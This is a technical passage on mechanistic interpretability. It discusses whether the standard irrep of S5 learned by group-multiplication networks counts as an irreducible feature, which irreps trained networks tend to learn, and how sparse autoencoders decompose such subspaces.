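Four numbers are enough to specify a point in the space of the standard irrep, and each neuron in the ρ-set circuit reads only one number from each input. It may therefore seem odd to say that the subspace cannot be split into one-dimensional features. People who call such a subspace irreducible can mean three different things:

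- Algebraic: the group as a whole maps no line in the subspace to itself.
- Statistical: no choice of axes breaks the cloud of activations into parts that are independent or that never occur together.
- Descriptive: no list of one-dimensional features describes the activations exactly.

For the standard irrep of S5, the algebraic claim is true, the statistical claim depends on the starting vector a, and the descriptive claim is false.

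### One-dimensional features that update by themselves

A single permutation can preserve many lines. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 only changes the sign of v₁ − v₂, the difference between the first two coordinates of a point v. But swapping places 2 and 3 turns it into v₁ − v₃, a different feature. A network that composes arbitrary permutations would need a feature that can be updated from its own value alone under every permutation.

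Suppose a network stores one number f(x) about each permutation x, and composing x with g multiplies this number by a factor that depends only on g:

f(gx) = λ(g) f(x).

If the group mapped some line in the subspace to itself, each group element g would multiply the coordinate f along that line by a factor λ(g). Unless f is zero everywhere, these factors form a one-dimensional irrep, and S5 has only two of these, the trivial irrep and the sign irrep. So f can have at most two values, one for even permutations and one for odd ones. It therefore carries at most one bit of information, but identifying one of 120 permutations takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. More features of this kind would not help, because they would all carry the same bit.

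In A5, these one-dimensional features carry no information. Composing x with a commutator, a product of the form ghg⁻¹h⁻¹, leaves f unchanged because the factors from g and h cancel those from their inverses. Let g send 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1, and let h send 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 1. Both are even, and their commutator sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Relabelling the numbers shows that every three-cycle is a commutator of elements of A5. The three-cycles generate the whole group, so f has the same value for all 60 elements.

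The argument also covers updates more general than multiplication by a factor. Suppose each g rearranges the finitely many possible values of the stored number by a rule that either keeps or reverses their order. A rearrangement that keeps the order must leave every value in place, and only one rearrangement reverses it. The permutations that leave every value in place therefore form a subgroup that is either all of S5 or half of it, and the only subgroup with half the elements is A5. So f again depends at most on parity.

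A single number can carry more information if updates can reorder its values. Let f(x) be the place, from 1 to 5, to which the permutation x sends object 1. Then f(gx) = g(f(x)), so g and the old value determine the new one. But g can rearrange the five values in any way, so the update needs a lookup table. A linear map can make the same update if each of the five places has its own direction in activation space. If we subtract their average from each, the five directions span four dimensions, and the group acts on that four-dimensional space by the standard irrep.

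### The statistical definition

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that does not involve a group, to distinguish language model features that need several dimensions from collections of simpler features that happen to share a subspace. They define a feature as a function that maps some of the inputs to points in a d-dimensional space, so the distribution of inputs gives a distribution of points.

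A feature is reducible under their definition if some rotation and shift of the space divides the coordinates into two parts, a and b (here a is a part of the feature, not the starting vector), that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The feature is separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The feature is a mixture: it combines two distributions that do not overlap, and b is always zero in one of them. Their example is a one-hot code for breeds of dog, in which each breed has its own direction and only one direction is active at a time.

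With q for the distribution of the remaining points, we can write the mixture condition as

p(a, b) = w p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) q(a, b),

where w is between 0 and 1 and δ places all the probability at b = 0.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

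S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, so an index of zero means that the feature is separable. The mixture index measures how many of the points can lie close to one hyperplane, a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space:

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ).

The vector v and the number c specify the hyperplane, and ε sets the width of a band around it relative to the spread of the points. Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1. A high index means that the feature resembles a mixture.

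### The same irrep can pass or fail

If all 120 permutations are equally common and the starting vector is (4, −1, −1, −1, −1), the cloud has five equally common points. The first coordinate is 4 at one of them and −1 at the other four, so those four lie on one hyperplane and the mixture index is 0.8.

The four points on the hyperplane form a tetrahedron. If we put the origin at its centre, the fifth point has a nonzero coordinate only along the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane. The feature's components within the hyperplane and perpendicular to it are therefore never both nonzero. We can then split the tetrahedron into a triangle and a point in the same way, and so on, until only a one-hot code remains. Engels and colleagues give a one-hot code on a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron) as an example of a mixture. By their definition this feature is reducible,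 although the group acts on it by an irrep.

The starting vector (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) gives a cloud of 120 points, and the first coordinate takes each of its five values at 24 of them. A hyperplane that fixes one coordinate at one of these values therefore contains a fifth of the points. No other hyperplane contains more, and the same is true for any starting vector with five different coordinates. The mixture index is thus 0.2 for a sufficiently narrow band.

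The 120-point cloud is also not separable. A separable cloud is a product of smaller clouds in perpendicular subspaces, as the corners of a rectangle are a product of two pairs of points. If this cloud were separable, each of its symmetries would permute those subspaces. S5 preserves none of these subspaces, so it would have to exchange either two planes or four lines. It cannot exchange two planes because A5 preserves no plane in this space, and it cannot exchange four lines because S5 has no subgroup with exactly four cosets.

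Other examples show that the algebraic and statistical tests can disagree in both directions:

| Cloud | Points | Smaller subspaces closed under the group | Largest share on one hyperplane | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5, a = (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 5 | None | 4/5 | No |
| S5, a = (3, 3, −2, −2, −2) | 10 | None | 6/10 | No |
| S5, a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) | 120 | None | 24/120 | No |
| S4 as rotations of a cube, a = (1, 1, 1) | 8 | None | 4/8 | Yes |
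| Addition modulo 7, frequency 1 | 7 | None over the real numbers | 2/7 | No |
| Addition modulo 113, frequencies 1 and 2 | 113 | Two planes | 4/113 | No |

The eight points from S4 are the corners of a cube. Each coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other two. But rotations of the cube can move one axis onto another, so a coordinate's value after a rotation can't always be computed from its old value alone.

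The clock with frequencies 1 and 2 shows the opposite disagreement. Its four-dimensional space splits into two planes that the group rotates separately, but the position on one circle determines the position on the other, so the parts are far from independent. No hyperplane contains more than 4 of the 113 points. However, a well-placed band with ε = 0.1 contains more than a third of them.

### Why finite clouds need care

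Engels and colleagues wrote their strict definition for probability densities, under which a hyperplane normally has probability zero. In a finite cloud, every point has positive probability, so any hyperplane that contains some but not all of the points meets the mixture condition as written. Even the 120-point cloud would count as a mixture, with w = 1/5, because 24 of its points lie on a coordinate hyperplane.

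The condition, taken literally, would also exclude the paper's best-known example, the circle on which language models represent the days of the week. In an idealised version with seven evenly spaced points, a line through two of them gives a mixture with w = 2/7.

We can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to compare indices instead of applying the strict definition. The 120-point cloud has an index of 0.2, so it is less like a mixture than the seven points, whose index is about 0.29. The second is to use another wording that Engels and colleagues give for the mixture condition, that a and b cannot be active at the same time. Every point must then lie in one of two perpendicular subspaces. The five-point cloud meets this requirement, but the other two do not, because each subspace could hold at most 24 of the 120 points, and two perpendicular lines can hold at most four of the seven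 points on a circle.

Engels and colleagues calculated both indices only in two dimensions. They projected each candidate feature onto planes spanned by neighbouring principal components and averaged the scores. This method would be unreliable for the standard irrep, because PCA returns arbitrary planes there. One possible reason Engels and colleagues give for finding so few multidimensional features is that most need more than two dimensions.

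Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) still use the definition in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. They gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" and tried to recover the position of X on the celestial sphere from the activations. In all but one of the models, a linear fit predicted the positions of held-out objects well, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees at best. They call the sphere irreducible because it is not a product of one-dimensional features. This is the independence condition, which the sphere fails because the squares of its three coordinates must sum to 1. The algebraic test would give the same answer, since no line is preserved by every rotation of the sphere. But they leave open what the models use the sphere for, so there is no known computation in which the models rotate it.

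### A definition based on interventions

Engels and colleagues call their definition "purely statistical and not intervention based". In an appendix they consider an alternative that depends on how the network uses a subspace. Suppose we replace the part of the activation that lies in some subspace with the corresponding part from another input. The subspace is sufficient for a task if the network then always gives the other input's answer. A sufficient subspace is reducible if it divides into two perpendicular subspaces that are each sufficient, and if processing them separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as processing them together.

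For networks that multiply group elements, they state that being reducible under this alternative definition implies being reducible in the standard algebraic sense. They describe the result as a tensor product, but two closed subspaces side by side form a direct sum. The converse fails for a network that stores the standard irrep and the sign irrep. Its five-dimensional space splits algebraically into four dimensions and one, but the sign alone does not identify a permutation, so the space is not reducible under the alternative definition. Engels and colleagues did not make this their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, and they wanted to discover features without choosing a task first.

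### The case for yes-or-no features

Coset membership provides an exact description of the standard irrep in one-dimensional features. For each object k and place i, let m(k, i) be 1 if x sends k to i and 0 otherwise. With the five vectors bᵢ from the worked circuit, the activation for any starting vector a is

ρ(x)a = Σ a[k] · m(k, i) · bᵢ,

where the sum runs over all 25 pairs of an object and a place. Exactly five of the 25 features are active for each permutation, and the formula has no error term.

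For a single orbit, several of these features share a line, because whether object 1 or object 2 goes to place i affects only how far the point lies along bᵢ. In the full 16-dimensional matrix-entry space, each feature has its own direction. The feature values are the entries of the permutation matrix, up to a constant, so a linear readout can recover each of them exactly.

The coset features are close to an ideal case of the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels and colleagues summarise as the claim that language models store everything along one-dimensional lines and that each activation is a sparse sum of such features. The coset features meet both requirements, and each has a simple meaning, such as "object 1 goes to place 5". They also match the neurons, because a neuron in the circuit corresponds to one such statement about the product xy and always outputs zero when the statement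 is true. Stander and colleagues concluded from the output weights that trained networks use the truth values of the 25 statements almost exactly as a code for the permutation.

If "irreducible" means that no set of one-dimensional features can describe the activations, the standard irrep is not irreducible. A reader can recover the whole permutation from an activation by reading off five values.

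### What the list of features leaves out

The description does not show how the features change when the network composes permutations. The permutation gx sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when x sends it to the place that g moves to 5. Multiplying by g therefore turns each question about where an object goes into another question of the same kind.

Suppose we know only that x does not send 1 to 5, and we then apply a permutation g that swaps places 4 and 5. The composed permutation sends 1 to 5 exactly when x sends 1 to 4. This is true of 24 of the 96 permutations that do not send 1 to 5, so knowing whether x sends 1 to 5 is not enough to tell whether the composed permutation does. We would also need to know whether x sends 1 to 4, and other choices of g would require the same information about places 1, 2 and 3.

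Composing from the left turns each of the five questions about object 1 into one of the same five, and no smaller set of them is closed in this way. Exactly one of the five answers is yes, so four of them determine the fifth, and these four independent numbers are the four dimensions of the standard irrep. The algebraic claim therefore applies to the coset features themselves. Apart from their sum, which is always 1, no weighted sum of the five answers updates by itself. If the network also composes from the right, the object changes as well as the place, and only the full set of 25 questions is closed.

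The features also can't be adjusted one at a time if the activation is to keep corresponding to a permutation. Changing the answer to "does 1 go to 5?" from no to yes requires changing another answer about object 1 from yes to no, as well as at least one answer about another object.

We could also describe the activations exactly by defining 120 features, one for each permutation, and using each permutation's point in the cloud as its feature's direction. Exactly one feature would be active at a time. Any finite set of activations can be described this way, so an exact description alone does not show that a network uses the features in it.

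The same problem came up in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Suppose a network processes red and blue squares and circles. Its activations might be describable either with separate features for color and shape or with one feature for each combination, such as "red square". The post argues that the activations of a single layer cannot show which of these features the network uses. One commenter replied that either description would be valuable if people could understand it. One of the authors answered that the individual neurons also describe the activations completely faithfully, but are not a good explanation just because of that.

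For S5, the later computation provides some of the missing evidence. The trained neurons read the left input along the five directions bᵢ, which favours the coset description over a list of 120 unrelated permutations. But Wu and colleagues could not guarantee any accuracy from the cosets alone, and also had to specify how the neurons fit together.

### One feature or several?

Researchers who study language models disagree about whether a multidimensional feature is one unit or several one-dimensional features. The 2024 work on weekday circles led Chris Olah to separate two meanings of "linear" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that a feature occupies a single line. The second is that features combine by addition and scaling a feature changes its intensity. Olah considered the second more important and noted that it can also hold for multidimensional features.

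In Olah's account, each point of a multidimensional feature defines a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning, so the feature resembles an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is privileged. Olah suggested that treating the collection as one feature is more natural if it is continuous, for example if a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Another question was whether some set of one-dimensional features provides especially natural axes.

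*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text to decide when to start a new line. Ten features in a sparse dictionary, each active over a range of counts, describe the count well, and so does position along a single curve that lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions. They argue that splitting a model into many small features and interactions makes the explanation more complex, which they call a "complexity tax", and that a geometric description can reduce this complexity. However, they found that the geometric approach took a lot of researcher time, and it is easiest to apply when researchers already know which quantity the model is tracking.

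*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability methods should treat geometric objects, as well as individual directions, as basic units, partly because changing an activation along a single direction can push it off the curve or surface where the model's normal activations lie. The standard irrep has a similar problem. Changing one coordinate of a point in an orbit, and adjusting the others only enough to keep their sum at zero, usually gives a point that represents no permutation. But the paper's theory assumes smooth curves and surfaces, while an S5 orbit consists of isolated points.

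It is also hard to say how many features of language models need several dimensions, because the answer depends partly on the method. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that the dominant concepts in the language models it studied are often close to linear, but that one-dimensional decompositions discard the geometry around them. In one layer of Qwen 3.5, most of the features its method learned had very few dimensions when training encouraged sparsity, and a minority had more. When training did not encourage sparsity, most features used every dimension available.

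Some authors avoid the choice by defining features broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, whether a direction or a low-dimensional curved surface. It adds that increasing or suppressing the feature should change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

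Under such a definition, both the four-dimensional subspace and the individual coset features could count as features of an S5 network. Olah's criteria favour treating the coset features as separate, because there are no permutations between the points in the cloud and the trained neurons single out five directions. But the way the features update favours treating the subspace as one unit, because to compute any of the five answers about object 1 after an arbitrary composition, the network needs access to the others.

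## Which irreps do networks learn, and where have they been seen?

Each of the five irreps of S5 with more than one dimension gives every permutation a different matrix, so a network could in principle compute the whole group with any one of them. But trained networks use some of these irreps much more often than others, and the order of frequency does not simply follow dimension.

### Fifty training runs on S5

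Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 with the same architecture but different random seeds. They counted an irrep as learned if the correlation between its character and the network's scores was above 0.005, a low threshold.

The sign and standard irreps appeared most often. The two five-dimensional irreps and the standard irrep times the sign appeared less often, and these three were about equally common. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks used two irreps, typically sign and standard.

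Networks usually learned the sign irrep first. In the main run, it appeared around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. Some networks that never generalised also learned the sign irrep early. In a run with another seed, the loss on unseen pairs fell once, levelled off, and fell again after the network learned a five-dimensional irrep around epoch 100,000.

These frequencies depend on how the networks were trained. Their loss requires only that the right answer score well above the others, which one or two irreps can achieve. A network trained with squared error has to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 119, and this target contains all seven irreps in proportion to the squares of their dimensions. A network without the six-dimensional irrep would miss 36/120, or 30%, of the target's squared length.

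### Why dimension is a poor predictor

Networks learned the standard four-dimensional irrep clearly more often than the twisted one, and they often learned five-dimensional irreps as well. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to favor irreps with smaller matrix-entry spaces. In that case, a network would learn an arbitrary one of the two four-dimensional irreps, or both, and would not need the five-dimensional ones.

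The preference for the standard irrep is more surprising because Chughtai and colleagues found that the twisted irrep performs better for the same total weight. It does so because its character separates the right answer from the wrong ones by a wider margin. Both characters equal 4 for the right answer, but the highest value for a wrong answer is 2 for the standard character and 1 for the twisted one, so the right answer leads by 2 and 3 respectively. This advantage largely disappears once a network has also learned the sign irrep, because adding the sign character can raise the standard character's lead to 3 but can't raise the twisted character's lead any further.

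A theorem about simplified training also ranks irreps by dimension. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, studies networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. In an early stage of training, before the neurons influence one another, each neuron's weights climb an energy function that measures how strongly the neuron's activation depends on the correct answer. With the complete multiplication table as training data, every peak of this function lies in a single real irrep or in a pair of complex conjugates. For a group with M elements and a real irrep of dimension d, the height of the peak is

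E = M / (8d).

In S5, this gives 15 for the sign irrep, 3.75 for both four-dimensional irreps, 3 for the five-dimensional ones and 2.5 for the six-dimensional one. Tian also proves that a number of random training pairs proportional to d² M log M is enough to preserve a peak. This bound is 16 times as large for a four-dimensional irrep as for the sign irrep, and 36 times as large for a six-dimensional one. The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality, so we cannot use it to determine which irreps' peaks the 5,760 training pairs in the S5 experiments are enough to preserve.

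The energy function cannot explain why the standard irrep is more common than the twisted one, because squaring treats them alike. Let s and t be the signs of x and y. To turn a standard neuron into a twisted one, we multiply its two input functions by these signs:

(s·l(x) + t·r(y))² = l(x)² + r(y)² + 2st·l(x)r(y).

Only the last term changes. It is multiplied by st, the sign of xy, which does not affect how strongly the neuron depends on the answer.

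A ReLU does not have this symmetry. With the worked circuit's evenly spaced values, entries of ρ(xy) account for 11.8% of a standard neuron's variance but only 6.6% of a twisted neuron's. The four S5 transformers that Chughtai and colleagues list individually show a similar gap, with shares of 12.4% and 12.5% in the two that learned the standard irrep and 8.4% and 7.6% in the two that learned the twisted irrep. These averages include neurons for the sign irrep. A standard neuron therefore carries more of the information that the output layer uses, which may give it an advantage early in training.

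### Counting vectors instead of dimensions

Wu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on the size of the smallest ρ-set. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in that set. The standard irrep therefore needs 25 neurons, while the twisted one needs 100, which is most of a 128-neuron network.

The table compares these numbers with the observed frequencies. The last two columns count the runs that Chughtai and colleagues list individually, four for each architecture.

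| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit | In the 50 runs | One-hidden-layer networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 | Among the two most common | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | Among the two most common | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 | Less common | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | Less common | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
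| First five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 | Less common | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | Never | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Wu and colleagues state that the order of the frequencies matches the order of the ρ-set sizes. ρ-set size explains why the standard irrep is more common than the twisted one, and why the six-dimensional irrep is absent, since it needs 400 neurons and the network has only 128. The agreement is weaker in the middle of the table, where one five-dimensional irrep needs only 36 neurons, almost as few as the standard irrep, but was about as common as the two irreps that need 100.

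The explanation also does not account for why training would favour small circuits. Weight decay penalises large weights, not the number of neurons. If the number of available neurons were the main constraint, wider networks should learn the irreps that need larger circuits more often. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S5 experiment with 32 to 256 hidden neurons and saw no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. They did see some competition for neurons in small networks, which sometimes dropped the sign irrep late in training and learned a higher-dimensional one instead.

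The transformers have 512 hidden neurons, so a 100-neuron circuit would take up less than a fifth of them. The twisted irrep was as common as the standard one in these four runs, as we would expect if the number of available neurons affected which irreps a network learns. But four runs are too few to establish this, and Wu and colleagues tested their circuit only in networks without attention.

### Two further groups, S6 and A5

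S6, the group of permutations of six objects, has two one-dimensional irreps, four five-dimensional ones, and five larger ones, of dimensions 9, 9, 10, 10 and 16. In the eight S6 runs that Chughtai and colleagues list, the networks learned only the sign irrep and five-dimensional irreps, which accounted for about 99% or more of the squared length of the input tables.

S6 is the only symmetric group with a relabelling of its elements that preserves the multiplication table but turns single swaps into products of three separate swaps. This relabelling groups the four five-dimensional irreps into two pairs, exchanging the standard irrep with one of the others and the remaining two with each other. Any difference in how often networks learn the two members of a pair must therefore come from the random starting weights or the random choice of training examples.

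The standard irrep of S6 and its partner each have a smallest ρ-set of six vectors, while the other two five-dimensional irreps need twelve. All four one-hidden-layer networks learned the standard irrep and the one that Chughtai and colleagues label 5d-b. Three learned the twisted irrep, and two learned the remaining one. All four transformers learned 5d-b, and none learned the standard irrep.

5d-b is probably the standard irrep's partner. In the one transformer that used only 5d-b, entries of ρ(xy) made up 9.57% of the neurons' variance. With evenly spaced values, that share would be 9.6% for a six-vector circuit and 5.7% for a twelve-vector circuit. If 5d-b is the partner, the one-hidden-layer networks learned the two irreps with small ρ-sets more often, as Wu and colleagues would predict.

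However, the size of the ρ-set doesn't predict how often networks learn the larger irreps. There are ten ways to split six objects into two groups of three. S6 permutes these ten splits, and subtracting their average gives a nine-dimensional irrep with a ρ-set of ten vectors. A complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons, compared with 144 for the twisted five-dimensional irrep. Three of the four one-hidden-layer networks learned the twisted irrep, but none of the eight networks learned the nine-dimensional one. Ordering these two irreps by dimension, rather than by ρ-set size, matches the results.

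The results for A5 are similar. The counts below combine four one-hidden-layer networks and four transformers:

| Irrep of A5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit | Runs that learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | 5 of 8 |
| Five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 | 3 of 8 |
| Three-dimensional (3d-a) | 3 | 12 | 144 | 7 of 8 |
| Three-dimensional (3d-b) | 3 | 12 | 144 | 6 of 8 |

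The three-dimensional irreps were the most common, even though they have the largest ρ-sets. A complete icosahedral circuit would need 144 neurons, but all four one-hidden-layer networks with 128 neurons learned at least one three-dimensional irrep, so they must have used something other than the complete circuit. This fits with Wu and colleagues' finding that most of their A5 networks deviated from the circuit. It also means that having too few neurons for a complete circuit cannot fully explain why networks never learned the six-dimensional irrep of S5.

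The results suggest that both dimension and ρ-set size matter. Neither alone accounts for all three groups, and no published formula combines them.

The evidence for both S6 and A5 includes measured subspaces and removal experiments. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the entries of ρ(xy) for the learned irreps in one-hidden-layer networks, the average loss on the training pairs rose to about 12 for S6 and 10 for A5. Guessing uniformly would give 6.6 and 4.1.

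### Other tasks with larger irreps

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained two-layer transformers on half of the S5 pairs, with 20 seeds. For each hidden unit in the first layer, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same product and found the strongest irrep in the result, ignoring the one-dimensional irreps. Sivasankar measured organisation by the share of units with the same strongest irrep.

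A network counted as organised if its score reached 0.5. For S5, this means that 60% of the units share an irrep, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly over the five candidates. However, one in twenty untrained networks had a share of at least 52%, so reaching the threshold is weak evidence by itself. More convincingly, the score rose a set amount above its untrained level sooner when Sivasankar used the irreps of S5 than when the group elements were listed in random order. The method counts how many units agree on an irrep but does not test whether the network uses it. Sivasankar has withdrawn an earlier claim that this kind of agreement causes grokking.

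Shutman and colleagues trained networks on longer expressions, which they call words, such as xyx. For the product xy, the two inputs and the output all use the same irrep, but in a longer word they can differ. If the output for xyx uses an irrep ζ, the left input x can use any irrep that occurs in the product of ζ with itself, because x appears twice. The right input y appears once, so it must use ζ.

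S4 has five irreps, which give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations for the two inputs and the output. The rule allows only 13 of them for xyx, and all 13 occur in the exact multiplication table for that word. In one of them, the left input uses the two-dimensional irrep while the right input and the output use a three-dimensional one. Longer words allow more combinations. One word with five occurrences of x and six of y allows 61.

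The theorem describes the task, not what a network learns, so Shutman and colleagues also projected the weights of trained networks onto the irreps' matrix-entry spaces. They report that the networks split the task into a small number of these combinations. They mainly analysed their networks with multiplying units, and found qualitatively the same behaviour in ordinary networks. Ordinary networks with squared activations and 64 hidden neurons, trained on 70% of the pairs for xyx in S4, reached a median accuracy of 98% on unseen pairs.

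### Multiplication without inverses and an infinite group

Two studies from 2026 go beyond finite groups, but neither found an irrep of three or more dimensions. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply numbers modulo 165. These numbers don't form a group under multiplication because many have no inverse. For example, 5 has no inverse because multiplying by 5 sends both 1 and 34 to 5.

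The numbers still fall into eight classes according to the factors they share with 165, and each class is a group with its own identity element. In multiplication modulo 15, for example, 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a group with 6 as the identity. Chen and colleagues found that a few frequencies accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the embeddings for each of the larger classes. They argue that the network first identifies the class of the product, then uses a version of the character method to compare candidates within it.

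Because multiplication of numbers is commutative, every class is an abelian group, and its real irreps are at most two-dimensional. A test with larger irreps would need a non-commutative table, such as the table for the 256 functions from a set of four objects to itself under composition. The 24 functions that have inverses form S4.

Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, studied an infinite non-abelian group, the symmetries of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. Coxeter groups are generated by reflections, and this one has three generating reflections. The transformer read a sequence of up to 36 reflections and predicted which reflections could come first, or last, in a shortest sequence that produces the same symmetry.

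This group has irreps of up to six complex dimensions, so larger features are possible in principle, but Grigsby and colleagues examined the network's attention patterns and did not measure irreps. The patterns led them to two results about the group, which they proved. One is that the first six letters of a sequence in a standard form determine which reflections can come first, so a network can solve that version of the task without tracking the whole symmetry.

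The following table lists the evidence for irreps of three or more dimensions by task:

| Task | Irreps above two dimensions | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product in S4 | Three-dimensional | Fit of a tetrahedron, with accuracy guarantees (Wu and colleagues) |
| Product in S5 | Both four-dimensional and both five-dimensional | Measured subspaces and removal experiments (Chughtai and colleagues); fitted circuits with accuracy guarantees (Wu and colleagues) |
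| Product in S6 | All four five-dimensional | Measured subspaces and removal experiments (Chughtai and colleagues) |
| Product in A5 | All four of its larger irreps | Measured subspaces and removal experiments (Chughtai and colleagues); fit of an icosahedron (Wu and colleagues) |
| Product in C7⋊C3 | Pair of complex three-dimensional irreps | Measured weights (He and colleagues) |
| Product in any finite group | Any | Theorems for squared activations (He and colleagues; Tian) |
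| Longer words in S4 | Both three-dimensional | Theorem about the task; projection of trained weights (Shutman and colleagues) |
| Multiplication modulo 165 | None possible | Measured frequencies (Chen and colleagues) |
| Symmetries of a triangular tiling | Not measured | Attention patterns (Grigsby and colleagues) |

### What would count as evidence in a language model

None of these studies reports such a subspace in a language model or any other network that was not trained on a group operation. Chughtai and colleagues left open whether their results apply to larger models that perform practical tasks. The closest case so far is the celestial sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich recovered from language models. It is three-dimensional, but no computation is known to rotate it.

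Finding a subspace on which S5 acts would not be enough to show that a model has learned an irrep of S5. Suppose a model reads stories in which five people change seats, and we record one average activation for each of the 120 seating arrangements. A large model's activation space has thousands of dimensions, so the 120 activations will usually be linearly independent. If they are, then for every permutation g, some linear map sends the activation for each arrangement x exactly to the activation for gx. Together these maps form a representation that contains every irrep of S5. The same would be true of 120 random vectors, because the argument uses only linear independence.

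An observer would need to show that the model favours a particular irrep and uses it:

- The matrix-entry space of the irrep should contain much more of the variance than chance predicts (about 13% for the standard irrep).
- Linear maps fitted on some arrangements and stories should predict the activations for others. Within the subspace, their traces should match the irrep's character.
- Replacing the part of the activation in this subspace with the part from another arrangement should change the model's later answers to match that arrangement, including after further swaps in the story.

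The last test matters most because a model could pass the first two by storing only where one person sits, with one direction for each seat. If the model also updates the replaced arrangement correctly when people move again, that is evidence that it uses the subspace to compose permutations.

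## What does a sparse dictionary do to such a subspace?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a natural first tool for finding features in a language model, because we usually don't know in advance which group, if any, the model has learned, and an SAE doesn't require that knowledge. But an SAE can reconstruct the standard irrep of S5 without error from very different sets of atoms. The set with the lowest loss depends on how many atoms the SAE may use, not on what the network does with the subspace.

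### What the objective rewards

For each activation h, the encoder computes a coefficient cⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · h + tⱼ) for every atom dⱼ, where training sets the vector eⱼ and the number tⱼ. The standard version of training minimises the average of

|h − Σⱼ cⱼdⱼ|² + λ Σⱼ cⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the coefficients. Every atom has length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. Engels and colleagues write the penalty as the number of active atoms, but gradient descent can't minimize a count, so in practice SAEs use a smoother quantity such as the sum. Another common design, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

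The L1 penalty favors codes whose coefficients have a small sum. If unit-length atoms, scaled by their coefficients, add up to an activation h, then by the triangle inequality the coefficients sum to at least the length of h. The sum equals that length only if every active atom points in the direction of h. The exact code with the lowest L1 penalty is therefore a single atom in that direction, and an SAE with enough atoms can have one for every activation that occurs.

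The loss has no term for the relation between atoms, so spreading a subspace over 100 atoms adds no extra penalty if few are active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues make the same point about curved features, noting that the loss rewards reconstruction but not keeping a geometric object together.

### Sixteen dimensions from 25 atoms or 120

The following examples are calculations, not measurements on trained SAEs, and gradient descent need not find the cheapest code.

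Suppose the activation for each permutation x consists of the 16 entries of its matrix ρ(x) in the standard irrep. In coordinates where the group acts by rotations and reflections, every such activation has length 2. One exact dictionary has an atom for each of the 25 statements "x sends object k to place i". With the vectors bᵢ from the worked circuit,

ρ(x) = Σₖ b₍ₓ₍ₖ₎₎ bₖᵀ,

where the sum runs over the five objects. Each of the five matrices in the sum has length 4/5. With atoms of length one, the five active coefficients are therefore 4/5 each, and they add up to 4. No other non-negative combination of these 25 atoms gives ρ(x) with a smaller sum.

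An encoder can compute this code exactly. The dot product of ρ(x) with an atom is 1 if the atom's statement is true and −1/4 if it is false, so the ReLU sets the false ones to zero, and multiplying by 4/5 gives the true ones their correct coefficients.

The other exact dictionary has 120 atoms, one in the direction of each permutation's activation. A single atom with coefficient 2 then reconstructs ρ(x), so the sum of the coefficients is half that of the coset code. The encoder needs a threshold to zero out the atoms for the ten permutations that differ from x by a swap, because their dot product with ρ(x) is 1, compared with 2 for the correct atom.

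The L1 penalty thus favours a list of memorised elements once the dictionary has enough atoms to hold the list. At λ = 0.1, the lowest loss the SAE can reach is 0.39 with the coset atoms and 0.20 with the list, if it can shrink the coefficients slightly to reduce the penalty. Penalising the number of active atoms would also favour the list, which needs 1 active atom where the coset solution needs 5. A dictionary of 120 atoms is not unusually large for a 16-dimensional space, since researchers often use eight times as many atoms as dimensions, which would be 128 here.

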